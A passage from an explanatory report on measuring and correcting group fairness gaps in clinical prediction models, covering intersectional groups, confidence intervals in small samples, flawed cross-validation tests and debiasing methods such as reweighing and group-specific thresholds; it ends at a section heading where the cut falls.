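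The least encouraging results come from *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), which measured gaps between groups defined by race and gender together. It applied a range of debiasing methods to seven types of model that predicted strokes in 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method reduced the equalized odds gap, and on average the gap grew by 7 percentage points. Combining methods reduced the gap in 26.2% of runs, but on average it grew by 16 points.

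The same methods generally worked on artificial datasets that Souligne and colleagues designed to contain the bias each method targets. In real records, nobody knows in advance which bias is present. The stroke data were also a harder test because the development and test patients came from different states and years. Black patients made up 9% of the development set and 28% of the test set, and the stroke rate rose from 7% to 15%.

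A few combinations did well. For example, reweighting the training data and then averaging several random forests cut the equalized odds gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points and barely changed accuracy. However, Souligne and colleagues picked this result out of many, so it needs confirmation on new patients. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. The starting gap for the support vector machine model is 17 points in one table but 50 according to the changes listed in another.

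### How much data intersectional groups need

Correcting for one attribute can miss or harm a group defined by a combination of attributes, so developers can try to correct for the combinations directly. Lett and colleagues compared the two approaches in their emergency admission models, protecting race and gender separately in one version and each combination of the two in another. They repeated the comparison 100 times, dividing the data differently each time.

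At the hospital with 160,016 visits, the uncorrected model missed an average of 14.2% of admissions across the intersectional groups. Protecting the attributes separately reduced this to 13.2%, and protecting the combinations reduced it to 12.5%, a modest further improvement of 7 per 1,000 admissions. Overall performance hardly changed. The method was designed to reduce the highest miss rate in any group instead of making all the rates equal, so raising the miss rate in groups that were doing better would not have served its objective.

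That study had far more data than most, and its method for calibrating risk scores ignored groups with less than 0.1% of the visits, or about 160. Even so, the results for the smallest groups were imprecise. At a second hospital, which treats children, the corrected miss rate for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys was 10.3%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 29.3%. The data included only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native children of either sex.

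The number of groups multiplies with each attribute added. Two sexes, three age bands, five racial categories and three levels of education make 90 groups. The running example has 16 cases in group B, so dividing them by sex and two age bands would leave about 4 in each group. An analyst who checks more groups will also see more of them fail by chance.

The number of cases in the smallest group matters most for the equal opportunity ratio. If a group makes up 0.1% of patients and a condition has 10% prevalence, a hospital would need about 250,000 patients in its test data to have 25 cases in that group. It would need more patients to train the model.

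In the test data of Al Noman and colleagues, the 30 groups had between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of 5 deaths per group. Only 10 groups had at least 100 patients and 5 deaths. Retraining also used small groups, because it cut every group to the size of the smallest. If the groups had the same proportions in the training data as in the test data, each would have been left with about 37 patients and about 4 deaths, for a total of roughly 1,100 of the 17,883 training stays.

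The retraining lowered false positive rates from about 31% to 23% for patients with Medicare and from 23% to 18% for the other two insurance types. But error rates remained unequal even with equal numbers of patients in each group, partly because the groups still had different death rates. Balancing the deaths as well would have required up to 60 categories instead of 30.

A hospital with less data can choose a few combinations in advance, based on clinical evidence. Wang and colleagues checked Black men because earlier research had found that doctors were especially likely to misdiagnose them with schizophrenia. Checking one such group requires enough cases only in that group and the comparison group, rather than in all 90 groups.

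## How much of a gap in a small dataset is chance?

The equal opportunity ratio of 0.75 in the running example depends heavily on group B's 16 cases, of which the classifier detected 9. Detecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, and detecting one fewer would lower it to 0.67.

Some published clinical datasets are just as small. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* tested a model that predicts which patients won't respond to the drug infliximab. In a validation set of 97 patients, the model identified 10 of the 19 male non-responders and 4 of the 6 female non-responders. The smaller rate divided by the larger is 0.79, just below the cut-off. If the model had missed one more woman, the ratio would have risen to 0.95 and the model would have looked fairer, even though it was less accurate. The paper sensibly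 draws no firm conclusion about fairness from groups this small.

### Putting an interval around each ratio

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Here the true value is the ratio the classifier would have over a very large number of similar patients. Analysts usually calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, because 0.5 and 2 are then equally far from 1. If the classifier detects *a* of the *m* cases in group A and *b* of the *n* cases in group B, then:

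standard error of the log ratio = √(1/*b* − 1/*n* + 1/*a* − 1/*m*)

For the 200 patients, this is √(1/9 − 1/16 + 1/36 − 1/48) = 0.236. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.462, which converts back from logarithms to a factor of 1.59. Dividing and multiplying the equal opportunity ratio by this factor gives an interval from 0.47 to 1.19. The data are compatible with a classifier that detects cases in group B half as often as in group A, and with one that detects them slightly more often.

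Seven eighths of the variance under the square root comes from group B, so collecting more patients from group A, the larger group, would barely narrow the interval. Even with an unlimited number of cases in group A, the interval would run from 0.49 to 1.16.

The same formula works for the demographic parity ratio, with flagged patients in place of detected cases and all patients in place of all cases. The standard error is √(1/16 − 1/80 + 1/48 − 1/120) = 0.25, and the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.82. Although this ratio uses all 200 patients, it is no more precise than the equal opportunity ratio, because the classifier flagged only 16 people in group B. Still, 0.50 is far enough from 1 that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the difference in prevalence is a much better one.

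*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair until they show otherwise. Data from a small group are unlikely to rule out either presumption about equal opportunity. The interval from 0.47 to 1.19 contains 1, so the optimist can still presume that the classifier is fair, but it also contains values well below 0.8, so the pessimist can still presume that it is unfair.

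### How often a fair model fails

Suppose a classifier has a 75% chance of detecting each case in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. In a sample with 48 cases in group A and 16 in group B, the two detection rates will still differ by chance. If a model fails when the smaller rate is less than 0.8 times the larger, this one would fail in 18.2% of samples by the binomial distribution. That total includes 10.8% in which group B has the lower rate and 7.4% in which group A does.

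If the analyst checks four attributes, each dividing the cases 48 to 16, the chance that at least one check fails is 1 − 0.818⁴, or 55%. This assumes that the classifier detects each case independently of the others and that the four results are independent. The second assumption is rarely true, because the same missed patients count in every check. If all four attributes divided the patients the same way, the chance would be 18%.

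The same assumption matters when a model fails on all four. If the results were independent, a fair model would fail on all four about once in 900 samples, so such a failure would be strong evidence of a real problem. If the attributes overlap, a fair model could fail this way far more often.

Small samples can also hide real gaps. If the true detection rates were the 75% and 56% observed in the running example, the measured ratio would still be 0.8 or higher in 39% of samples this size.

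One way to reduce false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of checks. With four checks, each interval has to be 98.75% instead of 95%, which widens the one for the equal opportunity ratio to 0.42–1.35. The correction also makes real gaps easier to miss, so it can't make up for a lack of cases.

### Comparing the best and worst of many groups

With many groups, dividing the smallest rate by the largest exaggerates the disparity. Chance has probably raised the highest observed rate and lowered the lowest, and the ratio compares only those two. If a fair classifier has a true detection rate of 75% in every group, and each group has 16 cases, the ratio falls below 0.8 by chance in 28% of samples with two groups, 81% with five and 98% with ten.

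Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem by simulation. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and tried six ways of summarising the differences between groups, including the ratio and the difference between the highest and lowest group values. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A model could therefore appear less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

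To correct for this, they measure the variance of the rates across groups and subtract the part that chance would produce. If every group has 16 cases and a true detection rate of 75%, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The correction removes this variation, so the estimate is near zero when the groups' true rates are equal.

Calculating an interval for this variance is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws patients at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make thousands of artificial datasets of the same size. The analyst then recalculates the measure in each one and takes the middle 95% of the results. But resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 groups that the model served equally well, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected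 variance never contained the true value of zero. After a correction for both sources of variation, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

The correction changed the conclusion for a classifier trained on US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The variance doesn't show which groups are worse served, so the analyst still needs each group's rate and its interval.

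### Why repeated cross-validation overstates certainty

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide the patients into ten parts, train a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. The ten resulting scores are not independent, because any two of the training sets share eight of their nine parts. Using a standard significance test, such as a paired t-test, on these scores to decide whether a debiased model beats the original therefore violates the test's assumption of independence.

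Statisticians have long known of the problem. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces the advice against such tests to a 1998 paper by Dietterich, but the advice has had little effect. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from leading journals that tested differences between models in this way, and found that 97% ignored the dependence.

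To measure how often the usual tests give false positives, one study compared pairs of models that had no true difference. It made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of labels at random in each, and trained the same algorithm on both. A sound test should give a significant difference 5% of the time. Over 420 scenarios, the usual tests gave one 19% of the time after a single round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time when the round was repeated 30 times. With enough repetitions, the rate approaches 100%. Repeating cross-validation makes the average score more stable, but it adds no patients, and the tests are calculated as if every repetition were new evidence.

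The effect on a fairness ratio is just as serious. If an analyst repeated cross-validation 30 times on the 200 patients, got the same results each time, and pooled the predictions, group B would appear to have 480 cases when it has only 16. The interval for the equal opportunity ratio would shrink from 0.47–1.19 to 0.69–0.82.

One widely used remedy, the Nadeau–Bengio correction, enlarges the variance to allow for the overlap. It multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/*J* + (test size ÷ training size), where *J* is the number of scores, rather than by 1/*J* alone. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which repeated ten-fold cross-validation produces 50 differences between two models, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.000055, while the corrected test gives 0.091, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

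The correction requires assuming how strongly the scores are correlated, because ordinary cross-validation doesn't provide enough information to estimate the correlation. Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which splits the data in half so that each repetition gives a pair of independent results, and uses these pairs to estimate the correlation. In their own comparison with 12 other tests, SHARP had the best overall balance of false alarms, power and accurate intervals.

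A simpler approach for a fairness ratio is to keep one prediction per patient, from a model that did not train on that patient, and to resample patients instead of scores. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, took this approach and kept all of a person's recordings together when resampling, which matters for data such as EEG segments. But resampling the predictions doesn't capture how much they would change if the model were trained on different patients.

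### Intervals for very small groups

The formula for the log ratio fails when the counts are very small or extreme. If a classifier detected all 16 cases in a group, the formula would give that group zero uncertainty. The bootstrap has the same weakness, since every artificial dataset drawn from 16 detected cases would also have a detection rate of 100%. An exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, runs from 79% to 100%. However, exact intervals are often wider than they need to be.

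The Wilson interval is a common compromise for a single rate. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* used it for sensitivity in small subgroups because it is more reliable than the simplest formula when cases are few. In the running example, the Wilson interval is 33% to 77% for group B and 61% to 85% for group A.

These two intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't show that the difference could be due to chance. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) called a gap in sensitivity substantial only when the two groups' intervals did not overlap, which is a stricter requirement than a direct test of the difference. For example, if a classifier detected 75 of 100 cases in one group and 61 of 100 in another, the intervals would overlap, yet a direct test would give a p-value of about 0.03. It is better to calculate one interval for the ratio or the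 difference itself.

### Bayesian estimates and unlabelled patients

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each detection rate, called a prior, and updates it with the data. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the data from the 200 patients give about a nine in ten chance that the true detection rate is lower in group B, but only about a six in ten chance that the true ratio is below 0.8. These probabilities are easier to use than a p-value, but a flat prior adds no information, so the uncertainty is as large as before.

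A hierarchical model adds information by treating the groups as related. It estimates how much groups typically differ and pulls each small group's estimate towards the others, which statisticians call borrowing strength. This makes the estimates more stable, but if a small group really is badly served, the model may pull its estimate too close to the rest and hide the gap the analyst was looking for.

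*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) combined this idea with data from people whose outcomes were unknown. A hospital may have thousands of patients with a risk score but no confirmed diagnosis. The method uses the labelled patients to learn how scores correspond to actual risk in each group, sharing information between groups, and then corrects the scores of the unlabelled patients. If the classifier flags 100 unlabelled patients whose corrected risk is 60%, they count as about 60 true positives. The same calculation for patients who were not flagged gives the expected number of missed cases, and the true positive rate can be estimated from the two counts.

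They tested the method by hiding most of the labels in standard datasets about income, credit and criminal justice, none of them medical. For a neural network predicting income, with 200 labelled people, the ordinary estimate of the gap in true positive rate between men and women was wrong by 16.3 percentage points on average. A flat prior reduced the error to 14.3 points, and adding the unlabelled people reduced it to 4.3. But for a neural network on German credit data, the average error in the estimated gender gap rose from 0.7 points to 1.6.

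The method depends on correcting the scores accurately. Ji and colleagues found that its intervals became too narrow as the number of labelled people grew, probably because the curve they used to correct the scores didn't quite fit. The method also can't fix label bias, because it carries any errors in the recorded diagnoses over to the unlabelled patients.

### A test that adapts to the size of the group

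Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed cut-off with a test that changes its method when data are scarce. For demographic parity, it works as follows:

1. Count the flagged and unflagged patients in the group of interest and among everyone else, which gives four counts.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate the difference in selection rates and a standard 95% interval around it.
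3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior instead. Draw thousands of plausible pairs of rates, calculate the difference for each pair, and take the middle 95%.
4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero, and otherwise report that the data don't establish one.

For equal opportunity, the test uses the same procedure but includes only patients who have the condition. In the running example, the four counts are 9, 7, 36 and 12, so the test uses the Bayesian method. The interval for the gap runs from about 44 percentage points lower in group B to 7 points higher. This includes zero, so the test finds no violation. For demographic parity, the counts are 16, 64, 48 and 72, so the test again uses the Bayesian method. The interval for group B's selection rate runs from about 32 to 7 points lower than group A's, so the test finds a violation.

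Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on census and criminal-justice data, using 20 random splits into training and test sets. In some small groups, the gap exceeded the fixed limit, but the interval was too wide to support a violation. In one of these groups, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half the splits, while the test consistently showed no violation. One large group had a gap that was below the limit but too consistent to be chance.

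The switch at 30 is a rule of thumb, but the results hardly depend on it. On the census data, the test found 1,097 violations across all groups and divisions with the switch at 30, and 1,098 with the switch at 10. Using the standard interval almost everywhere raised the number to 1,159, because that interval is too narrow in tiny groups. In a group of two people, the standard and bootstrap intervals were both about one percentage point wide, while the Bayesian interval was 68 points wide.

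Some groups are too small for any result to establish a violation. If a classifier flags 10% of all patients, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can find that it is flagged too rarely, even if the classifier flags none of them. The test also doesn't measure whether a gap matters, and in a very large group it will detect a difference too small to affect anyone's care. The published procedure doesn't adjust for the number of groups tested.

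### How many cases are enough

Researchers can calculate in advance how large a gap a study can detect. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) use the number of true cases in the smallest group to calculate the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of finding. Adapting their formula to the running example, with a detection rate of 75% and groups of 48 and 16 cases, gives about 35 percentage points, compared with the observed gap of 19.

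The approach was tested on synthetic data for 16 diseases. For each disease, the gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. The table shows the average gap over the diseases.

| Attribute | Gap (percentage points) | Cases in the smallest group | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 of 16 |
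| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 9.5 | 112 | 16 of 16 |

The gap by age is larger than the gap by disability, but it was never significant because the smallest age group had too few cases. An audit that listed only significant results would show no problem with age. The calculated minimum is approximate. Some attributes had gaps below their minimum that were still significant for all 16 diseases, partly because the largest gap need not involve the smallest group.

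Many fairness checks have far fewer cases than general guidance recommends for testing clinical prediction models. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such numbers as a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size needed for a chosen precision, because that size also depends on the model and the setting.

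Both recommendations concern a model's performance in a whole population, but for a fairness check it makes sense to apply them to each group. With 100 cases in each of two groups and a detection rate of 75% in both, the interval for the equal opportunity ratio would be about 0.85 to 1.17. If the true detection rates were 75% and 60%, a ratio of 0.8, a study would need about 150 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At group B's prevalence of 20%, finding 150 cases would take about 750 patients from that group alone, compared with the 80 in the example.

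A dataset can meet the usual standard for sample size overall and still fall far short of this. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a model for acute kidney injury that needed a recommended minimum of 511 patients for development. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients, and only some of those 13 would have the condition.

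## How do debiasing methods change the two ratios?

A developer who finds a gap between groups can change the training data, the training process or the way the classifier turns scores into decisions. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed, 123 changed the data, 212 changed the training and 56 changed the decisions, and some combined these approaches. The choice depends partly on what the developer can access. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) explain in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that changing the data requires the training set, and changing the training requires the model. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier can usually adjust only the classifier's decisions.

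### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing keeps every patient and every label but gives some patients more influence on the training than others. The weight depends on the patient's group and label:

weight = (share of patients in the group × share of patients with the label) ÷ share of patients with both

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. Suppose a training set has the same mix as the 200 patients in the running example. Group B makes up 40% of the patients, and 32% of all patients have the condition, so 12.8% would be cases in group B if group and condition were unrelated. The actual figure is 8%, so each of these cases gets a weight of 12.8/8 = 1.6.

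| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in group A | 48 | 0.80 | 38.4 |
| Non-cases in group A | 72 | 1.13 | 81.6 |
| Cases in group B | 16 | 1.60 | 25.6 |
| Non-cases in group B | 64 | 0.85 | 54.4 |

After reweighing, prevalence is 32% in both groups, so the classifier learns from data in which group and illness are unrelated. The weighting formula doesn't include detection rates or errors. Reweighing therefore pushes a classifier towards demographic parity, even if the developer only wanted equal detection.

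Developers may not realise which definition of fairness a debiasing method serves, because the documentation doesn't always make it clear. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 debiasing methods in five toolkits. They couldn't find the definition for three of the methods, including reweighing in AI Fairness 360.

In a logistic regression that has the group as an input, the effect of the weights is easy to calculate. They multiply every patient's odds of having the condition by the overall odds divided by the group's odds, which is 0.71 for group A and 1.88 for group B. A patient with a 50% risk would then score 41% in group A and 65% in group B. If the threshold stays at 50%, this has the same effect as keeping the original scores and using a threshold of 59% for group A and 35% for group B. (The calculation is exact only for large samples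 and a model of the right form.)

### Who bears the cost of reweighing

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, used simulated patients to find out which group loses when a developer reweighs. Prevalence was fixed at 10% in group B and set to 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the patients, which gave six conditions. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 patients for each condition. In each dataset, they trained six types of classifier on 7,000 patients, with and without weights, and tested them on the other 3,000.

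The most worrying results came from the condition where the minority had the higher prevalence. The table shows the averages for logistic regression, with the majority's miss rates derived from the published gaps.

| | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 12.6% | 11.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Miss rate | 30.7% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 38.9% |

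Both ratios divide the majority's rate by the minority's. After debiasing, the demographic parity ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the equal opportunity ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but 74% of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points, which means about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of that group.

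This was not visible in overall accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier in every condition. The figures imply that, among 10,000 patients, the reweighed model missed about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority, so the total hardly changed.

The cost to the group with the higher prevalence depended on its size, as the results for logistic regression show.

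| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Change in its members' odds | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients | −23% | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% of patients | −15% to −16% | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% of patients | −7% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

Reweighing moves each group's predicted risk towards the overall prevalence. A large group mostly determines that prevalence, so its predictions move little, while a small group's move much further.

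The other classifiers showed the same pattern. In a minority with the higher prevalence, reweighing raised the miss rate by 3.9 to 6.2 points, depending on the classifier, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 points in a majority. When prevalence was equal, it made almost no difference. The harm was clearest in the decision tree, whose miss rates for the higher-prevalence minority and the majority were 0.3 points apart before reweighing and 4.3 points apart in the opposite direction afterwards.

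Reweighing looks much better when the minority has the lower prevalence, as group B does in the running example. In that condition, the minority's miss rate fell by 11.2 points and the majority's rose by only 2.0.

The simulation treated every label as correct. Ionescu and colleagues note that if a minority's cases are under-recorded, as can happen with postpartum depression, raising that minority's predicted risk may correct an error. The group input was also the only way the simulated classifiers could tell the groups apart. In real data other inputs carry some of the same information, and hospitals often leave race out of their models, so the effects may differ.

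Changes in the ratios also depend on how many patients have scores near the threshold. This may be why reweighing did so little to some of the networks that detect depression from brain recordings. One network that made few errors had a demographic parity ratio of 1.32 before reweighing and 1.31 after. If nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, a moderate change in the odds moves few patients across the threshold.

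### Changing labels and adding patients

Massaging changes labels until both groups have the same prevalence. It relabels some cases as healthy in the group with the higher prevalence, and relabels the same number of healthy people as cases in the other group. To limit the damage from relabeling, it picks people near the decision boundary, whose labels are least certain according to a preliminary model.

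In the running example, this would take about 10 changes in each group. Prevalence would then be about 32% in both, but 10 of the 26 people labelled as cases in group B would have no such condition in their records. Waller and colleagues note that critics consider methods that change the dataset intrusive. The objection is especially strong for medical records, because the developer is training the classifier on diagnoses that no doctor made. Massaging makes sense only if there is good reason to think the original labels missed cases in group B.

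Like reweighing, massaging targets demographic parity. In the depression dataset Rest, equalising prevalence would require changing about six labels for each sex. A third of the men labelled as depressed (6 of 18) would then be men the study had classed as healthy. That fits the apparent excess of false alarms in healthy men after massaging on this dataset.

Resampling draws a new training set from the old one, choosing some patients more than once and leaving others out. If each patient's chance of being chosen is proportional to their reweighing weight, resampling has the same effect as reweighing on average, but adds some randomness. That randomness matters in a small dataset, because a few of group B's 16 cases might appear several times and others not at all.

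Other methods create artificial patients by combining or varying real ones. FairSMOTE, for example, balances the training data by both group and label. In the running example, the largest of the four combinations is the 72 healthy people in group A, so bringing the others up to that size would require 56 artificial cases in group B. All 56 would be variations on 16 real people, so the classifier couldn't learn from them how the condition looks in members of group B who are unlike those 16. Prevalence in the training data would also be 50% in both groups, so the classifier would learn to overestimate everyone's risk unless the developer corrected for it.

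Kwok and colleagues used a different kind of augmentation, blending pairs of recordings and their labels in random proportions until the data contained equal numbers of men and women. This doesn't remove the difference in prevalence, and the demographic parity ratio changed by less than 0.04 in seven of their eight combinations of dataset and network.

### Changing the training

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. The simplest way to include fairness is to add a penalty for the gap:

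new loss = prediction loss + λ × |true positive rate in A − true positive rate in B|

Penalising the gap in true positive rates between groups targets equal opportunity, while penalising the gap in selection rates targets demographic parity. The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the penalty. Kwok and colleagues penalised the gaps in both true positive rates and false positive rates, with a separate λ for each. They calculated the rates from predicted probabilities because a count of yes-or-no answers doesn't change smoothly as the network learns.

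Neural networks usually train on small batches, and the method estimates the gap separately in each batch. A batch of 50 from the running example would contain about four cases from group B. If the prediction for one of those four changed from 0 to 1, the group's estimated detection rate would rise by 25 percentage points, so the penalty would mostly reflect chance.

On the depression datasets, the equal opportunity ratio on the test data ended up further from 1 in five of the eight combinations of dataset and network, even though the penalty targeted the gap in detection. In the worst case, the ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.75. One possible reason is that the networks fitted their training data so closely that almost no gap remained there to penalise, even if there was a large gap for other people.

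Constrained training sets a limit on the gap instead of a price. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with any training algorithm that accepts weights. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes the method as an exchange between a learner and an auditor:

1. The learner trains a classifier without any fairness penalty.
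2. The auditor measures the gaps and raises the penalty most for the limit that the classifier exceeds by most.
3. The method converts the penalties into a cost for each possible error on each patient.
4. The learner trains a new classifier with these costs, and the process returns to step 2.
5. Training stops when neither side could gain more than a small, preset amount by changing its choice.

The penalties in step 3 determine which ratio improves. For equal opportunity, the method changes penalties only for people who have the condition, so the penalty for missing a case in group B might rise. For demographic parity, it lowers the penalty for flagging anyone in group B, whether or not they are ill. Reweighing doesn't offer this choice, and its weights stay fixed whatever gap the trained classifier has.

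The method produces a set of classifiers and picks one at random for each new patient. Agarwal and colleagues allow this because it can balance accuracy and fairness better than any single classifier. They also loosen the limits slightly, because gaps in the training data differ by chance from gaps in the population. A group with 16 cases would need much looser limits, which would have little effect.

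Adversarial debiasing trains two networks against each other. One predicts the condition, and the other, called the adversary, tries to guess the patient's group from that prediction. The predicting network adjusts itself to be accurate while making the adversary's guesses worse. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, explain how the adversary's information determines the target:

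- If the adversary receives only the prediction, the target is demographic parity.
- If it also receives the true label, the target is equalized odds.
- If it trains only on people who have the condition, the target is equal opportunity.

On US census data, their method brought the error rates of men and women to within about one percentage point of each other. Their proof that it works assumes a large enough training set and networks that settle on a stable solution, which they admit is hard to guarantee. In the running example, an adversary for equal opportunity would have 64 cases to learn from, 48 of them in group A. It could be right 75% of the time by always guessing A, and it would have only the other 16 cases to learn anything better from.

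*FairSplit* (2026) tested debiasing methods on a set of face photographs with one group cut to 5% of the training data. Adversarial debiasing left a gap in selection rates of 52.3 percentage points, compared with 54.0 without any debiasing. Two other methods reduced the gap to less than 20 points on the same data, so the group's small size alone doesn't explain why adversarial debiasing failed. Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which an adversary succeeded with a very small sample. A small group doesn't rule out adversarial debiasing, but it is a reason to check whether the adversary has learned anything.

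### Setting a separate threshold for each group

Methods applied after training do not change the classifier's scores. Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a different threshold for each group, which can target either ratio directly. The developer first scores a set of patients with known outcomes, preferably ones not used in training. The developer then calculates how many cases each possible threshold would catch and how many false alarms it would produce in each group, and picks thresholds that equalize the rate used in the target ratio.

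Suppose group A keeps its threshold of 0.50, where the classifier detects 75% of cases and flags 40% of patients. The table gives invented results for lower thresholds in group B.

| Threshold in group B | Cases detected (of 16) | False alarms (of 64) | Equal opportunity ratio | Demographic parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.44 | 10 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 0.41 | 11 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
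| 0.38 | 12 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.33 | 13 | 19 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A developer would lower the threshold to 0.38 to equalise detection, or further to 0.33 to equalise selection rates. Many other pairs of thresholds would equalise detection, for example at 60% or 90% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues choose the pair with the lowest total loss from errors.

If the vendor supplies only yes-or-no answers, the developer has no scores to apply a new threshold to and must change some answers at random. To raise detection in group B from 9 to 12 of the 16 cases, the developer would have to flag three sevenths of the people the program had passed as healthy. That would catch about 3 of the 7 missed cases but add about 24 false alarms, for a total of 31. With access to the scores, the same improvement brings total false alarms to only 13.

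Equal opportunity needs no randomness when scores are available, but equalized odds often requires it, because a single threshold in each group may not match both the true and false positive rates. The solution is to use two thresholds in a group. The classifier flags everyone above the higher threshold and nobody below the lower one, and decides the cases in between at random, with a set probability. It would be hard to justify to patients that two people from the same group with identical scores could get different results, or that one person could if the doctor ran the program twice.

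Separate thresholds also require each patient's group for every decision. Age and sex are usually in the record, but race or education may be missing or wrong, and some patients prefer not to give them. Constrained training needs the group only during training, which Agarwal and colleagues present as an advantage over threshold methods. An adversarially trained network can also make decisions without it.

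### Equal risk, different treatment

With thresholds of 0.50 for group A and 0.38 for group B, a patient who scores 0.45 is flagged only in group B. If the scores are accurate in both groups, two patients with this score are equally likely to be ill, but only the one in group B gets a follow-up. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023), a paper on threshold methods, states this objection to group-specific thresholds in its title.

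The objection is weaker if the scores are inaccurate. If the classifier underestimates risk in group B, a patient in group B who scores 0.45 may have a higher risk than a patient in group A with the same score. A lower threshold for group B would then treat patients with equal risk more equally. A developer can test for this by checking calibration in each group.

Even accurate scores may not explain why the groups differ. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical situations. In one, the best score uses group membership itself, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, so equalising the error rates removes a kind of profiling. In the other, the score uses only a factor such as income, which directly affects the outcome but is unequally distributed, so equalising the error rates means treating people with the same income differently. The joint distribution of scores,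 outcomes and groups is identical in both situations, so a developer can't distinguish them with any check that uses only those three things.

The objection also applies to methods that act earlier. In the running example, reweighing had the same effect as thresholds of 59% and 35%, which are further apart than the 50% and 38% here. Reweighing hides the different treatment in the training, while separate thresholds make it visible, which seems an advantage for a hospital that has to explain its decisions.

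### Changing only the uncertain decisions

Reject option classification changes only predictions whose scores fall in a range close to the threshold. In its usual form, it gives people in the disadvantaged group the favourable answer within that range, and people in the other group the unfavourable one. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and a flag is the favourable answer, this amounts to a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other.

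The rule acts on selection rates, so it targets demographic parity. It can run without labelled cases, which is convenient in a small dataset, but it does not check whether detection has become more equal.

It can also widen a gap if the developer picks the wrong group. Kwok and colleagues applied it to whichever sex had fewer participants. In the Mumtaz and MODMA datasets, that was women, whom the networks already flagged more often than men. The demographic parity ratio moved further from 1 in five of the six combinations and stayed the same in the other. In Rest, where men were the smaller group and the networks flagged them less often, the ratio moved closer to 1 with both networks.

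### Thresholds that fail on new patients

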